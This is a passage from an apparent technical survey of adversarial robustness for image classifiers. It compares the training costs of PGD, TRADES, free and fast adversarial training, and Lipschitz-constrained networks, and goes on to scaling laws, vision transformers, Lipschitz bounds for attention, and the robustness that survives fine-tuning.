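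An attack step needs the gradient only with respect to the image, so it can skip the weight gradients and take about two units of compute. PGD with K steps then takes 2K units for the attack and three for the update. With ten steps, the total is 23 units, or 7.7 times ordinary training. The common rule of thumb is eleven times, which counts ten forward-and-backward passes for the attack and one for the update. That figure is right for code that computes the weight gradients at every attack step and discards them.

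In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2019) timed ordinary and seven-step PGD training on a wide CIFAR-10 network. Ordinary training took 780 minutes and PGD training took 5,418, or 6.9 times as long. Counting operations gives a ratio of 5.7 if the attack steps skip the weight gradients, which they don't need, and 8 if they compute them.

TRADES takes slightly more compute than PGD training. Bartoldson and colleagues count 27 units for TRADES with a ten-step attack, nine times as many as for ordinary training. The attack takes 20 units, the clean prediction it compares against takes one, running the clean and attacked images through the network again takes two, and the backward pass through both takes four. Reusing the clean prediction would save one unit.

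A penalty on the input gradient requires no search of the input's neighbourhood. Computing the gradient takes two units, and differentiating through the forward and backward passes that produced it, as the update requires, takes about four more. The total is about six units, twice the computation of ordinary training. Penalties that also require a search, such as local linearity regularisation, need more computation.

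### Costs that come once per update

One round of power iteration sends a single vector through each layer and back, which takes about as much compute as two forward passes for one image. With a batch of 128 images, an ordinary update takes the equivalent of 384 single-image forward passes, so ten rounds add about 5%. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) confirms that the time grows linearly with the number of rounds. The overhead can be larger in practice because graphics processors are inefficient at running many small operations in sequence.

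Orthogonal layers have to recompute their weights after every update. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) points out that this computation does not depend on the inputs, so it takes up a smaller share of training time when batches are larger. In *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025), a constrained ResNeXt took 9.6% longer to train on TinyImageNet than an identical unconstrained network. Training time also depends on the type of layer. *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023), which introduced the SLL layer, reports that its small SLL network took less time per epoch than a large Cayley network.

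LipNeXt needs at most five extra matrix multiplications per update. For a weight matrix of width n, each takes about n³ operations. Applying the matrix at all P image positions in a batch takes about P · n² operations, and ordinary training takes three times that, so the overhead is at most about 5n/(3P). This would be about 14% for a width of 4,096 and a batch of 256 images with 14 by 14 positions each. LipNeXt also periodically resets the matrix's singular values, which takes a lot of computation but happens rarely.

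Hu and colleagues timed ImageNet training on eight H100 processors. A billion-parameter LipNeXt took 8.9 minutes per epoch, compared with 10.5 minutes for BRONet, which has 86 million parameters. LipNeXt was faster partly because it trains in 16-bit arithmetic, while BRONet's Fourier transforms need complex numbers, which current software handles only at higher precision. LiResNet, which uses power iteration, occasionally overflowed in the 16-bit format and had to use 32 bits.

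Semidefinite bounds require the most computation of these methods, because the computation needed to solve the semidefinite program grows with the cube of the number of activation units. Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025) compared ways to reduce this computation in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*. On a ResNet-18 for ImageNet, LipDiff, which turns the program into an eigenvalue problem, took 8.2 hours and 117 GB of memory. GloRo, which multiplies layer norms, took 36 minutes and 5.3 GB. Their own method took 26 minutes and 5.4 GB.

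The method of Abdeen and colleagues achieves this saving by checking each layer's constraint only on a random low-dimensional subspace, so the resulting bound is not certain. They claim that it holds with high probability. Suppose a layer with 1,024 inputs stretches one direction by 3 and maps all perpendicular directions to zero. Within a random subspace of 64 dimensions, the largest stretch is typically about 0.75, so the check would accept a bound four times too small. A strict certificate would require calculating the norms exactly after training. In any case, the reported bound for the ImageNet network, about 65,000, is too large for a useful certificate.

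The table lists the counts and the measured times. The times come from different networks and machines, so only those from the same experiment are comparable.

| Method | Counted cost (ordinary training = 1) | Measured time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | 780 min, CIFAR-10 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 5.7 | 5,418 min, same network |
| PGD, 10 steps | 7.7 | – |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 9 | – |
| Input-gradient penalty | 2 | – |
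| Power iteration, 10 rounds, batch of 128 | 1.05 | LiResNet (51M parameters): 5.3 min per ImageNet epoch |
| Orthogonal layers | 1 plus a fixed cost per update | ResNeXt: 9.6% overhead; BRONet (86M): 10.5 min per ImageNet epoch |
| LipNeXt | 1 plus up to five matrix multiplications per update | 1 billion parameters: 8.9 min per ImageNet epoch |
| Semidefinite bound | Cubic in the number of units | LipDiff: 8.2 hours, ResNet-18 |

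### "Free" and fast adversarial training

A single backward pass can produce gradients for both the weights and the image. PGD training uses only the image gradient from each attack step. "Free" training, which Shafahi and colleagues introduced, uses both. It runs the same batch m times in a row, and after each pass it updates the weights to lower the loss and the perturbation to raise it. To keep the total work the same as in ordinary training, it divides the number of epochs by m.

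With m = 8, free training took 785 minutes, five minutes longer than ordinary training. The network had 86.0% clean accuracy and 46.8% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255, about the same as Mądry's wide PGD-trained network.

In *Fast Is Better than Free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) went back to one-step training, which had given no robustness in Mądry's experiments. They changed FGSM to start from a random point within the budget of 8/255 and take a step of 10/255, slightly longer than the budget, before projecting the result back within it. By the count above, this takes five units, or 1.7 times as many as ordinary training.

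They trained a CIFAR-10 network to 45% robust accuracy in six minutes. On ImageNet, they reached 43% at 2/255 in 12 hours, compared with 50 hours for free training. Much of the speed came from a smaller network, 16-bit arithmetic and a learning-rate schedule that needs fewer epochs. The next table gives their CIFAR-10 results when all three methods used these speedups. The fast run in the table is longer than the six-minute run.

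| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD, 8/255 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 min |
| Free, m = 8 | 78.4% | 46.2% | 21 min |
| Fast | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 min |

PGD training still gave the most robust network, by more than four points, at nearly six times the cost of fast training.

### Catastrophic overfitting

In fast training, accuracy under PGD can fall from over 40% to nearly zero within about an epoch, while accuracy on the one-step training examples rises. Wong and colleagues called this catastrophic overfitting. It occurs when the training attack stops producing harmful perturbations, which distinguishes it from robust overfitting.

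A one-step attack usually lands far from the image, so training can lower the loss there while leaving it high at points in between. Suppose the loss is 0.5 at the image, 3 halfway to the edge of the budget and 0.1 at the edge. The one-step attack jumps to the edge, where the loss is 0.1, while PGD takes smaller steps and reaches the peak. Longer steps make this failure more likely. When Wong and colleagues raised the step from 10/255 to 16/255, robust accuracy fell from 46% to zero. As a remedy, they regularly ran a short PGD attack on a few training images and stopped training when accuracy against it dropped.

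Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, showed that the random start only postpones the problem. It shortens the average perturbation, which keeps the one-step approximation accurate at small budgets, but the collapse returns at larger ones. They even produced it in a network with a single convolutional layer. Their penalty, GradAlign, adds a multiple of

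1 − cos(gradient at x, gradient at x + η),

where η is a random point within the budget and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. The penalty is zero when both point the same way, as they do if the loss is linear.

At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, plain FGSM training ended at 0% robust accuracy, fast training at 45.1%, FGSM with GradAlign at 47.6%, and ten-step PGD at 50.0%. GradAlign makes training about three times as slow as plain FGSM because it has to differentiate through two input gradients. This slowdown removes much of its speed advantage over PGD with a few steps.

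N-FGSM avoids that extra computation. In *Make Some Noise*, de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022) add noise of up to twice the budget to each pixel value, take one FGSM step from there, and leave out the projection. The training image can therefore differ from the original by up to three times the budget. N-FGSM matched or exceeded GradAlign's robustness in about a third of the time. In 2025, Mehouachi and Jabari linked the collapse to gradients concentrated on a few input values. Their method uses this concentration to adjust the norm of the training attack between ℓ2 and ℓ∞, without noise or a penalty.

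None of these remedies guarantees that the collapse won't happen under a new architecture or budget. Checking for it with a multi-step attack during training takes little compute compared with repeating a failed run.

### Why robustness needs more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied two classes whose examples are drawn from Gaussian distributions centred at θ and −θ. If each of the d coordinates of θ is 1 or −1, and the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation σ of order d^(1/4), a single labelled example is enough to learn an accurate linear classifier. The classifier's weights are mostly noise, but over many coordinates the noise largely cancels and the signal adds up.

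An ℓ∞ attacker prevents the cancellation. If the classifier averages n examples, the noise in each weight has size σ/√n. The average score of a correct answer is about d, and the attack lowers it by ε‖w‖₁, which is about ε · d · σ/√n while noise dominates the weights. The score therefore stays positive only if n exceeds about ε²σ², or ε²√d. Schmidt and colleagues proved that every learning algorithm needs at least about ε²√d/log d examples, so none can do much better than averaging. Doubling both the height and the width of an image doubles √d, which roughly doubles the data requirement.

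In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2025) constructed a task where the gap is exponential. All inputs but one are randomly 1 or −1, and an arbitrary rule assigns a label to every combination of them. The last input is a tiny number whose sign gives the label. A classifier that uses only this number is always right, but an attacker can set it to zero. A robust classifier must instead apply the rule, which it can learn only for combinations that appear in the training data.

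With 23 inputs and 50,000 training examples, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, no learning algorithm can average more than 50.6% robust accuracy on this problem, even though a perfectly robust classifier exists. The first 22 inputs have about 4.2 million combinations, so the training set covers at most 1.2% of them, and the learner can only guess on the rest. This is a worst case because the rule is arbitrary, and photographs surely have more structure that a learner can exploit.

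Prach and Lampert found a milder version of the same problem in CIFAR-10. They split the images into principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. Removing the first 512 of the 3,072 components left only 2% of the variation, yet an ordinary network still classified about 85% of test images correctly. The remaining components are informative, but the differences along them are small enough for an attack to erase. The first 16 components contain 72% of the variation, but an ordinary network using them alone reached about 43% accuracy. A robust classifier has to rely on large differences between images, and some of the largest are not very informative.

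The gain of about five points of certified accuracy per doubling of the data came from experiments that held computation fixed by training for more epochs on smaller subsets. More computation on the same data helped much less. The networks had enough capacity for the existing data, since a 1-Lipschitz network could fit the training images almost perfectly even at a radius of 1, but it did much worse on test images. At five points per doubling, going from 62% to 90% would take about 50 times as many images. The real number is probably higher, because the gains must shrink as accuracy approaches 100%.

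### A scaling law for adversarial training

Diffusion models can supply the additional images. The quality of these images matters, and researchers usually measure it with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares statistics of generated and real images. A lower FID is better, and zero means the statistics match. Bartoldson and colleagues trained WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images, using seven generator settings with FIDs from 1.65 to 35.5. The study took 238 training runs and over 10²² floating-point operations.

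They fitted a formula that predicts the TRADES loss on attacked test images from the number of parameters N and the number of training images D. For perfect generated data, it is

loss = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89/D^0.23 + 0.48.

The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but the last does not, so it sets a floor on the loss. This floor is proportional to (1 + FID)^0.16, so worse data raises it, and it is 0.56 for the best generator. Data quality also changes the coefficient of the data term. In a separate fit, accuracy is roughly 1.26 − 0.75 · loss.

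For their largest network, the formula attributes about 0.06 of the loss to limited size, 0.08 to limited data and 0.56 to the floor. The total of 0.70 corresponds to about 73% robust accuracy, close to the measured result. With the current generator, the floor would remain even with unlimited size and data, limiting robust accuracy to about 84%.

Adversarial training takes about 7,822 · N · D operations, compared with the usual estimate of 6 · N · D for language models. The multiplier is larger because adversarial training uses 27 forward passes per image instead of three, and because convolutions apply each weight at many positions.

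Under the law, the network and the dataset should grow at about the same rate when the generated images are good. By this standard, the previous record network was too large for its data. With the same amount of computation, a network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million reached 71.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, about one percentage point above the old record. The new record of 73.7% took 366 million parameters and more than 10²¹ operations. That network was trained on 500 million samples drawn from 300 million distinct generated images, with some original CIFAR-10 images mixed in. Another network, trained only on generated images, reached 71.7%.

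### The plateau near 90%

With perfect data, the floor of 0.48 corresponds to about 90% robust accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that coming close to that accuracy would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors then available. That is hundreds of millions of times the computation used for the record.

The researchers suspected that some of the attacked images no longer matched their labels. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked test images that the record network got wrong. The people averaged 64% on these, about 25 percentage points lower than on the unaltered versions. Assuming they would have classified the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.5%.

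The study counted an image as valid if at least two of the four participants classified it correctly, or if one did with high confidence. The other 727 images, about 7% of the test set, were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the participants chose the same wrong class, such as "dog" for an image labelled "horse". The rest were too unclear to recognise. Without the invalid images, the record network's robust accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5%, and the estimate for people rises to 96.5%.

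The match between the human estimate and the predicted plateau is suggestive, but both figures are uncertain. A second version of the scaling law has a floor of 0.52 instead of 0.48, which puts the plateau at 87%. The prediction also extrapolates far beyond the compute of any run. The human estimate comes from a few participants who knew the dataset well and saw images designed to fool one particular network. Attacks on a more robust network might fool people more often, which would lower the estimate. Invalid images can also arise during training, and the network then learns from a wrong label. In one example, the ten-step training attack turned a horse into something between a horse and a dog.

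Later results are further evidence that data is important, but they don't test the plateau, because RobustBench still had no stronger network in April 2026. Prach and Lampert found that certified accuracy kept improving when they added generated images.

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, found a weaker effect of data in 36 image models. Ten times as much training data was associated with an attack success rate 3.2 points lower, and ten times as many parameters with a rate 13.4 points lower. However, most of the models had no adversarial training, and the attacks were visible changes of unlimited size, such as geometric masks and artistic renderings. Larger models also tended to have more training data, so these figures don't separate the two effects.

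For language models, adversarial training may take a smaller share of the original training compute as the models get larger. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) found that adversarial training of spam classifiers needed about 0.3% of that compute at the smallest size and 0.03% at the largest.

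## Transfer to other architectures

Researchers developed most of the methods described so far on convolutional networks. Adversarial training also works on transformers, the other main design for image classification, but it needs different training settings. Lipschitz bounds are harder to transfer, because each new kind of layer needs its own bound and the attention layers in a transformer have no global Lipschitz constant.

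A vision transformer typically cuts an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. It then alternates between attention layers, which mix information between tokens, and small fully connected networks, which process each token separately.

### Whether transformers are more robust

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) argued in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* that early comparisons suggesting transformers were much more robust than convolutional networks were unfair. Those studies typically compared a ResNet-50 with 25 million parameters to a transformer with 86 million, and the two networks also differed in training data, number of epochs and augmentation (random alterations of the training images, such as crops and blends).

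Bai and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a transformer with 22 million parameters. Both reach about 77% clean accuracy on ImageNet. Without adversarial training, DeiT-S was slightly more robust at a tiny ℓ∞ budget of 0.001, with 22.1% accuracy under AutoAttack against 17.8% for ResNet-50. At the usual budget of 4/255, both networks' accuracy fell to zero.

After adversarial training with a one-step attack, DeiT-S had 35.5% robust accuracy and ResNet-50 had 26.4%. The difference came from the activation function. ResNet-50 uses ReLU, while DeiT-S uses GELU, a similar function without the kink at zero. Replacing ReLU with GELU in ResNet-50 raised its robust accuracy to 35.5%, so attention gave no advantage in this comparison.

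A fair comparison has to tune each network separately, because the same settings don't suit both. ResNet-50 collapsed when Bai and colleagues trained it with AdamW, the transformer's optimiser. DeiT-S did train with the ResNet settings, but its clean accuracy was 6.6 points lower than with its own settings, and its accuracy under PGD was 8.4 points lower. Later work found that both types of network had a lot of room for improvement.

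### The settings that had to change

Data augmentation caused the most trouble. Transformers need heavy augmentation to avoid overfitting in ordinary training, but when it was combined with adversarial training, DeiT-S hardly learned at all and had about 4% accuracy under a five-step PGD attack. Bai and colleagues increased the augmentation strength gradually over the first ten epochs, which raised that accuracy to about 44%.

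Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022), in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, removed the heavy augmentation altogether. They worked mainly with XCiT-S12, a transformer with 26 million parameters and a modified form of attention. With the usual transformer settings it reached 28.7% under AutoAttack at 4/255, and three changes raised this to 41.8%:

- Increasing the training budget gradually over the first ten epochs added 0.7 points.
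- Keeping only light augmentation, such as crops and flips, added 9.4 points.
- Making weight decay ten times as strong added 3.0 points.

Clean accuracy also rose slightly. In ordinary training the same light settings lowered clean accuracy, from 80.5% to 79.0%, so the best settings for one kind of training are a poor guide to the other. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that the attack already regularises the network, and that adding heavy augmentation makes the training images too hard.

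The gain does not seem to come from gradient masking. Of the 2,345 images that XCiT-S12 still classified correctly after the two Auto-PGD attacks, FAB caused one misclassification and Square Attack caused none.

The light settings also helped other designs. They raised DeiT-S from 32.7% to 37.9%. ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network with some design features taken from transformers, failed to train with heavy augmentation but reached 44.4% with the light settings, more than the similarly sized XCiT-S12. PoolFormer-M12, a small transformer-like network, became unstable with the recipe's stronger weight decay and gained only 0.6 points from the other settings.

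A larger network also needed a stronger training attack. After training with a one-step attack, an XCiT with 104 million parameters scored slightly higher than one with 46 million under ten-step PGD, but lower under AutoAttack (43.8% versus 45.2%). Training the larger model with two attack steps raised its AutoAttack score to 47.6%.

*Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* seems to contradict the advice on augmentation. Its experiments started adversarial training from a network that was already accurate on clean images after ordinary training, and heavy augmentation then caused no collapse. The paper also tested a convolutional stem, in which a few small convolutional layers shrink the image in stages instead of cutting it into separate patches. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, with each row keeping the changes from the rows above.

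| Training | ConvNeXt-T | ConvNeXt-T, conv. stem | ViT-S | ViT-S, conv. stem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start, light augmentation, 50 epochs | 37.1% | 37.6% | 31.8% | 34.4% |
| + clean pre-training | 41.6% | 42.2% | 39.1% | 44.3% |
| + heavy augmentation | 46.5% | 47.5% | 39.2% | 44.0% |
| + 300 epochs instead of 50 | 48.6% | 49.5% | 44.0% | 48.1% |

Clean pre-training helped every network, and it helped the transformer most. Heavy augmentation added about five points to the convolutional network but almost nothing to ViT-S, a standard small transformer. The conflict with Debenedetti and colleagues is smaller than it looks, because pre-training stopped heavy augmentation from hurting the transformer but didn't make it useful within 50 epochs.

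These changes, including the new stem, improved ConvNeXt-T by 12 points and ViT-S by 16, and the best versions of the two designs were 1.4 points apart. The convolutional network was ahead on the attack used in training, while the transformer was ahead by two points under ℓ2 attacks, which neither had seen. With equal training, there is little sign of a large advantage for either design, contrary to the early claim that transformers are much more robust. Wang and Li's 71.0% on ImageNet did come from a transformer, but its size and its billion additional web images could explain the lead.

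### Why attention has no global Lipschitz constant

A linear layer multiplies its input by fixed weights. An attention layer first computes weights from the input and then multiplies the input by them. For tokens x₁ to x_N, the output at position i is

Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ · xⱼW_V, with Pᵢⱼ proportional to exp( (xᵢW_Q) · (xⱼW_K) / √d ),

where W_Q, W_K and W_V are trained matrices, d is the length of the vectors xᵢW_Q and xⱼW_K, and the weights Pᵢⱼ add up to 1 over j. The output is a weighted average of the tokens after multiplication by W_V, and tokens that match token i closely get more weight.

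Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that dot-product self-attention has no global Lipschitz constant in any ℓp norm. A small example shows why. Suppose each token is a single number, all the trained weights are 1, and the three tokens are 0, 10 and −10. The first token's product with every token is zero, so all three get equal attention weight and the first output is their average, 0. If the first token rises to 0.1, its products with the other two become 1 and −1, the attention weight shifts towards 10, and the first output rises to about 5.8, which is about 58 times the change in the token.

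With the tokens 0, 100 and −100, raising the first by only 0.01 moves its output to about 57.5, an amplification of 5,750. In general, when token i is zero, the slope of its output with respect to itself is

a · (variance of the tokens) + 1/N,

where a is the product of the query and key weights. The variance has no upper limit, so neither does the slope. A bound that multiplies the layers' constants together is then infinite, whatever the other layers do.

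### Replacing attention or bounding its input

Kim and colleagues proposed ℓ2 attention, which computes the weights from distances instead of products:

Pᵢⱼ proportional to exp( −‖xᵢW_Q − xⱼW_K‖² / √d ).

L2 self-attention has a global Lipschitz constant if W_Q equals W_K and the layer includes one extra linear step. The upper bound on this constant grows roughly with log N in the ℓ∞ norm and with √N · log N in the ℓ2 norm, where N is the sequence length.

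The ℓ2 bound is still large for images. Attention layers usually run several copies, called heads, in parallel. For 196 tokens and six heads of width 64, the bound is about 58 even if every weight matrix has spectral norm 1. Twelve such layers in sequence would have a bound of about 10²¹.

Kim and colleagues measured how much quality fell on a small language-modelling task, predicting text one character at a time. With eight layers, ordinary attention had an average test loss of 1.017 (lower is better) and ℓ2 attention 1.024. Dividing each ℓ2 attention layer by its ℓ∞ bound, so that it never amplifies a change in that norm, raised the loss to 1.079. Doubling the depth to 16 layers brought this version down to 1.029, which recovered most of the lost quality. The constrained layers also trained stably at depths where ordinary attention failed with the same fixed learning rate. The experiments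 did not test robustness to attacks.

Another option is to keep ordinary attention and limit its input, since attention has a finite Lipschitz constant on any bounded range. But in the one-number example the slope grows with the square of the range, so a range ten times as wide allows about a hundred times the amplification. Pixel values have a fixed range, which limits the input to the first block, but the range at every later block depends on the trained weights before it. Kim and colleagues note that squashing each layer's input into a fixed range would solve this, but could make gradients too small to train with.

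### Normalisation layers and residual connections

Most transformers already limit the input to attention with layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a token's values and divides by their standard deviation. But if a token's values are nearly equal, the standard deviation is close to zero, and dividing by it greatly magnifies small differences. Implementations usually add a small constant to the variance to prevent division by zero, which also makes the layer Lipschitz. With a typical constant of 0.00001, the layer can still magnify differences by a factor of about 316.

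Batch normalisation is easier to bound. During training it uses the mean and standard deviation of the current batch, so one image's output depends on the other images. After training it uses stored values and multiplies each channel by γ/s, where γ is a trained scale and s is the stored standard deviation. The layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest |γ/s| over the channels. A channel that hardly varied in the training data, with s = 0.05 and γ = 1, has a gain of 20.

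Merging batch normalisation with the linear layer before it is better than bounding the two separately. Suppose the linear layer multiplies two channels by 3 and 0.5, and batch normalisation then divides them by 3 and 0.5. Together they leave the input unchanged, so the true Lipschitz constant is 1, but the separate bounds of 3 and 2 multiply to 6.

Residual connections raise the bound of a block f from g to 1 + g, so twelve blocks with g = 2 have a bound of 3¹², or about 531,000. A weighted version divides the work between the blocks:

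((N − 1)/N) · x + (1/N) · f(x),

where N is now the number of blocks. Its constant is at most 1 + (g − 1)/N. For twelve blocks with g = 2, the bound for the whole network drops to about 2.6, and however many blocks there are, it stays below e^(g−1). If g is 1, the whole network is 1-Lipschitz. The price is that each block can change its input only slightly.

LipsFormer, a transformer that Qi and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines several of these changes. Brau and colleagues explain that it compares tokens by the angle between them, subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, and uses weighted residual connections. But it does not constrain the weight matrices, so its Lipschitz bound can grow without limit during training.

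### Transformers with enforced weight norms

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, also constrained the weights, bringing each matrix's norm back under a chosen limit after every training step. They removed layer normalisation, used the weighted residual connections, and divided the dot products in attention by d instead of √d. With that scaling, attention is 1-Lipschitz as long as no token's root-mean-square size exceeds 1.

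One of their methods, the soft cap, replaces each singular value s with t = s − αs³ and then replaces t with t + αt³. With α = 0.1, a singular value of 1 falls to 0.973, while a value of 0.1 barely changes. Dividing the matrix by its spectral norm would instead scale all the singular values by the same factor.

In tests on small networks, Muon, a recent alternative to the AdamW optimiser, gave lower losses than AdamW at a given Lipschitz bound. Muon's updates have a spectral norm of at most the learning rate η. If weight decay multiplies the weight matrix by 1 − λη at each step, a norm of 1/λ shrinks by exactly η before the update adds at most η back. Weight decay therefore strictly prevents the norm from growing past 1/λ.

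The table shows the main results for language models with 145 million parameters. Accuracy is the share of tokens (pieces of text) that the model predicts correctly.

| Model | Norm limit per matrix | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | None | None | 0.7 billion | 39.4% |
| LipsFormer | None | 10¹³⁰ | 0.7 billion | 30.1% |
| Enforced norms | 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% |
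| Enforced norms, soft cap | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% |
| Enforced norms | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% |

A Lipschitz bound of 10 reduced accuracy by almost half. Matching the ordinary transformer required four times as much training text and a bound far too large to certify anything. With a limit of 16 per matrix, the two-layer network inside a single block can have a Lipschitz constant of about 227. The tokens can also grow beyond size 1, which raises the bound on attention.

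The true constant is probably much smaller. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest internal value in the 10²⁶⁴ model was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary transformer. But a model with small internal values on ordinary text may still respond sharply to small changes in chosen inputs. Even the bound of 10 can't be compared directly with those of the 1-Lipschitz image networks, because Newhouse and colleagues measure a change by its largest root-mean-square size in any one token rather than by its total ℓ2 length.

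On the smaller and easier task of predicting Shakespeare's text, a transformer with 2 million parameters and a Lipschitz bound below 2 reached 60% accuracy. Its loss was lower than that of a published baseline, though Newhouse and colleagues warn that the baseline may be poorly tuned. They ran attacks only on simple fully connected CIFAR-10 networks. They compared two networks with 45% clean accuracy, and the one with a bound of 15 lost accuracy more slowly under ℓ2 attack than the one with a bound of 7,619. Whether the same holds for transformers is untested.

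Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional models, and they consider Lipschitz control of transformers more useful for stable training than for certification. LipNeXt, the largest of the certified image networks, does not use attention.

### What a new architecture requires

Adversarial training needs only a loss and its gradients, so the min-max objective and PGD apply unchanged to any differentiable network. The training settings must be retuned by experiment for a new architecture, but this requires no new theory. AutoAttack can then test how robust the trained network is.

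The rules for combining layers in sequence or by addition also stay the same, as does the margin certificate, which uses only the final scores and L. Each unfamiliar layer needs a new derivation of its constant, in the norm of the threat model. If that constant depends on the size of the layer's input, as in ordinary attention, the proof must also bound that size at every depth. A poor training setting usually lowers accuracy somewhat, but one layer without a finite bound leaves the whole network without a Lipschitz certificate. Randomised smoothing avoids this problem because its proof makes no assumption about the layers.

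## Transfer to other tasks and other kinds of attack

Developers often take a network that someone else trained on a large dataset and fine-tune it, continuing to train it on a smaller dataset for a new task. If the original network was adversarially trained, they would like to keep its robustness without repeating the computationally intensive attack at every step. They also need robustness to attacks that the training did not include, because a real attacker can choose a different norm, budget or goal.

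### Robustness after fine-tuning

Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning*, measured how much robustness a network keeps when it is retrained on only clean images. They took Mądry's CIFAR-10 network and a similar one for CIFAR-100, reset the last few blocks of each, and retrained those blocks on clean images from the same dataset. The networks stayed robust when they retrained only the final layers, but robustness dropped suddenly as they included more blocks. Robustness therefore seems to depend mainly on the earlier layers, which turn the image into a list of features, rather than on the last layer, which turns the features into class scores.

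They then froze all but the last layer, which they retrained for a new task. An adversarially trained source network moved from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 had 72.1% clean accuracy and 17.7% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255. An ordinary source network had 83.1% and 0%. So some robustness transferred, but Mądry's network, trained adversarially on CIFAR-10 itself, had 45.8% accuracy under the same attack.

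Networks kept more of their robustness when the new task was more similar to the original one. In one experiment, researchers split CIFAR-100 into two sets of 50 classes and adversarially trained a network on one set. Its robust accuracy was 25.2% after they retrained its last layer for the same classes, and 15.9% after they retrained it for the other 50.

Transferring from a robust ImageNet network gave better clean accuracy. At a budget of 5/255, its CIFAR-10 version had 88.3% clean accuracy and 22.7% robust accuracy, compared with 53.1% robust accuracy for the same architecture adversarially trained on CIFAR-10. But with very few training images per class, the frozen network did better on both measures than adversarial training on the new task. This fits the earlier finding that adversarial training needs a lot of data.

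In one experiment, adding five hidden layers on top of an ordinary ImageNet network seemed to raise its accuracy on CIFAR-100 under PGD from 0% to 6.6%. Shafahi and colleagues suspected vanishing gradients and switched to the Carlini–Wagner loss, which doesn't flatten out when the network is very confident, and accuracy fell back to zero. Networks built on robust features stayed robust under both losses.

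Freezing the features costs clean accuracy, so Shafahi and colleagues also retrained the whole network with a penalty

λ · ‖new features − source features‖₂

on each clean image. In the move from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, a negligible penalty gave 89.1% clean accuracy but only 0.6% robust accuracy. With λ = 0.005 the figures were 79.4% and 17.6%, so the network was about as robust as the frozen one and seven points more accurate.

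Fine-tuning also changes the robustness of networks that had no adversarial training. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, 2025) tracked this change in vision transformers, using a very small attack budget of 1/255. On Caltech-256, a dataset of everyday objects, clean accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 updates. Robust accuracy rose to about 25% by update 400 and then fell to about 10%, a decline that a developer who checks only clean accuracy would miss. Methods that adjusted only a few parameters in or near the attention layers lost robustness slightly more slowly than methods that retrained the whole network.

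### Limiting amplification during transfer

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *CARTL*, used a Lipschitz argument to keep more of the robustness. Retraining the later layers lets the network adapt to the new task, but those layers can also amplify whatever differences an attack causes in the frozen features. Their method therefore rescales each retrained weight matrix after dividing it by its spectral norm:

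W ← β · W / σ(W), with β at most 1.

It also adds a second penalty to the source network's original adversarial training, which keeps the features of each attacked image close to those of the clean one.

The table gives the clean accuracy of a network trained on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, and its robust accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack at 8/255. The fine-tuning used no adversarial examples.

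| Blocks retrained | Plain fine-tuning | With norm limit | With norm limit and feature penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 83.2% / 25.2% | 83.7% / 26.3% | 85.5% / 28.5% |
| 6 | 86.9% / 25.4% | 86.9% / 28.0% | 87.8% / 30.9% |
| 8 | 90.8% / 18.5% | 90.9% / 30.0% | 91.3% / 29.3% |

The norm limit matters most when many layers change. With eight blocks retrained, it added more than 11 percentage points of robust accuracy without reducing clean accuracy, and the feature penalty gave no further improvement. Without either, keeping the source network's batch-normalisation values raised robust accuracy from 14.4% to 18.5%. In transfer from CIFAR-100 to German traffic signs, the full method raised robust accuracy from 30.3% to 47.3%.

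Despite the limit, the retrained layers can still amplify changes to their input. Chen and colleagues flatten each convolution's filters into a matrix and use that matrix's norm, which doesn't account for the filters overlapping as they slide across the image. A 3-by-3 filter whose nine entries are all 1/3 has a flattened norm of 1, yet it triples the brightness of a uniform image. With β = 0.4, such a layer could still amplify a change by a factor of 1.2. Batch normalisation can also undo part of the rescaling. The robustness gains are therefore measured rather than certified, and PGD with a fixed step size is a weaker test than AutoAttack.

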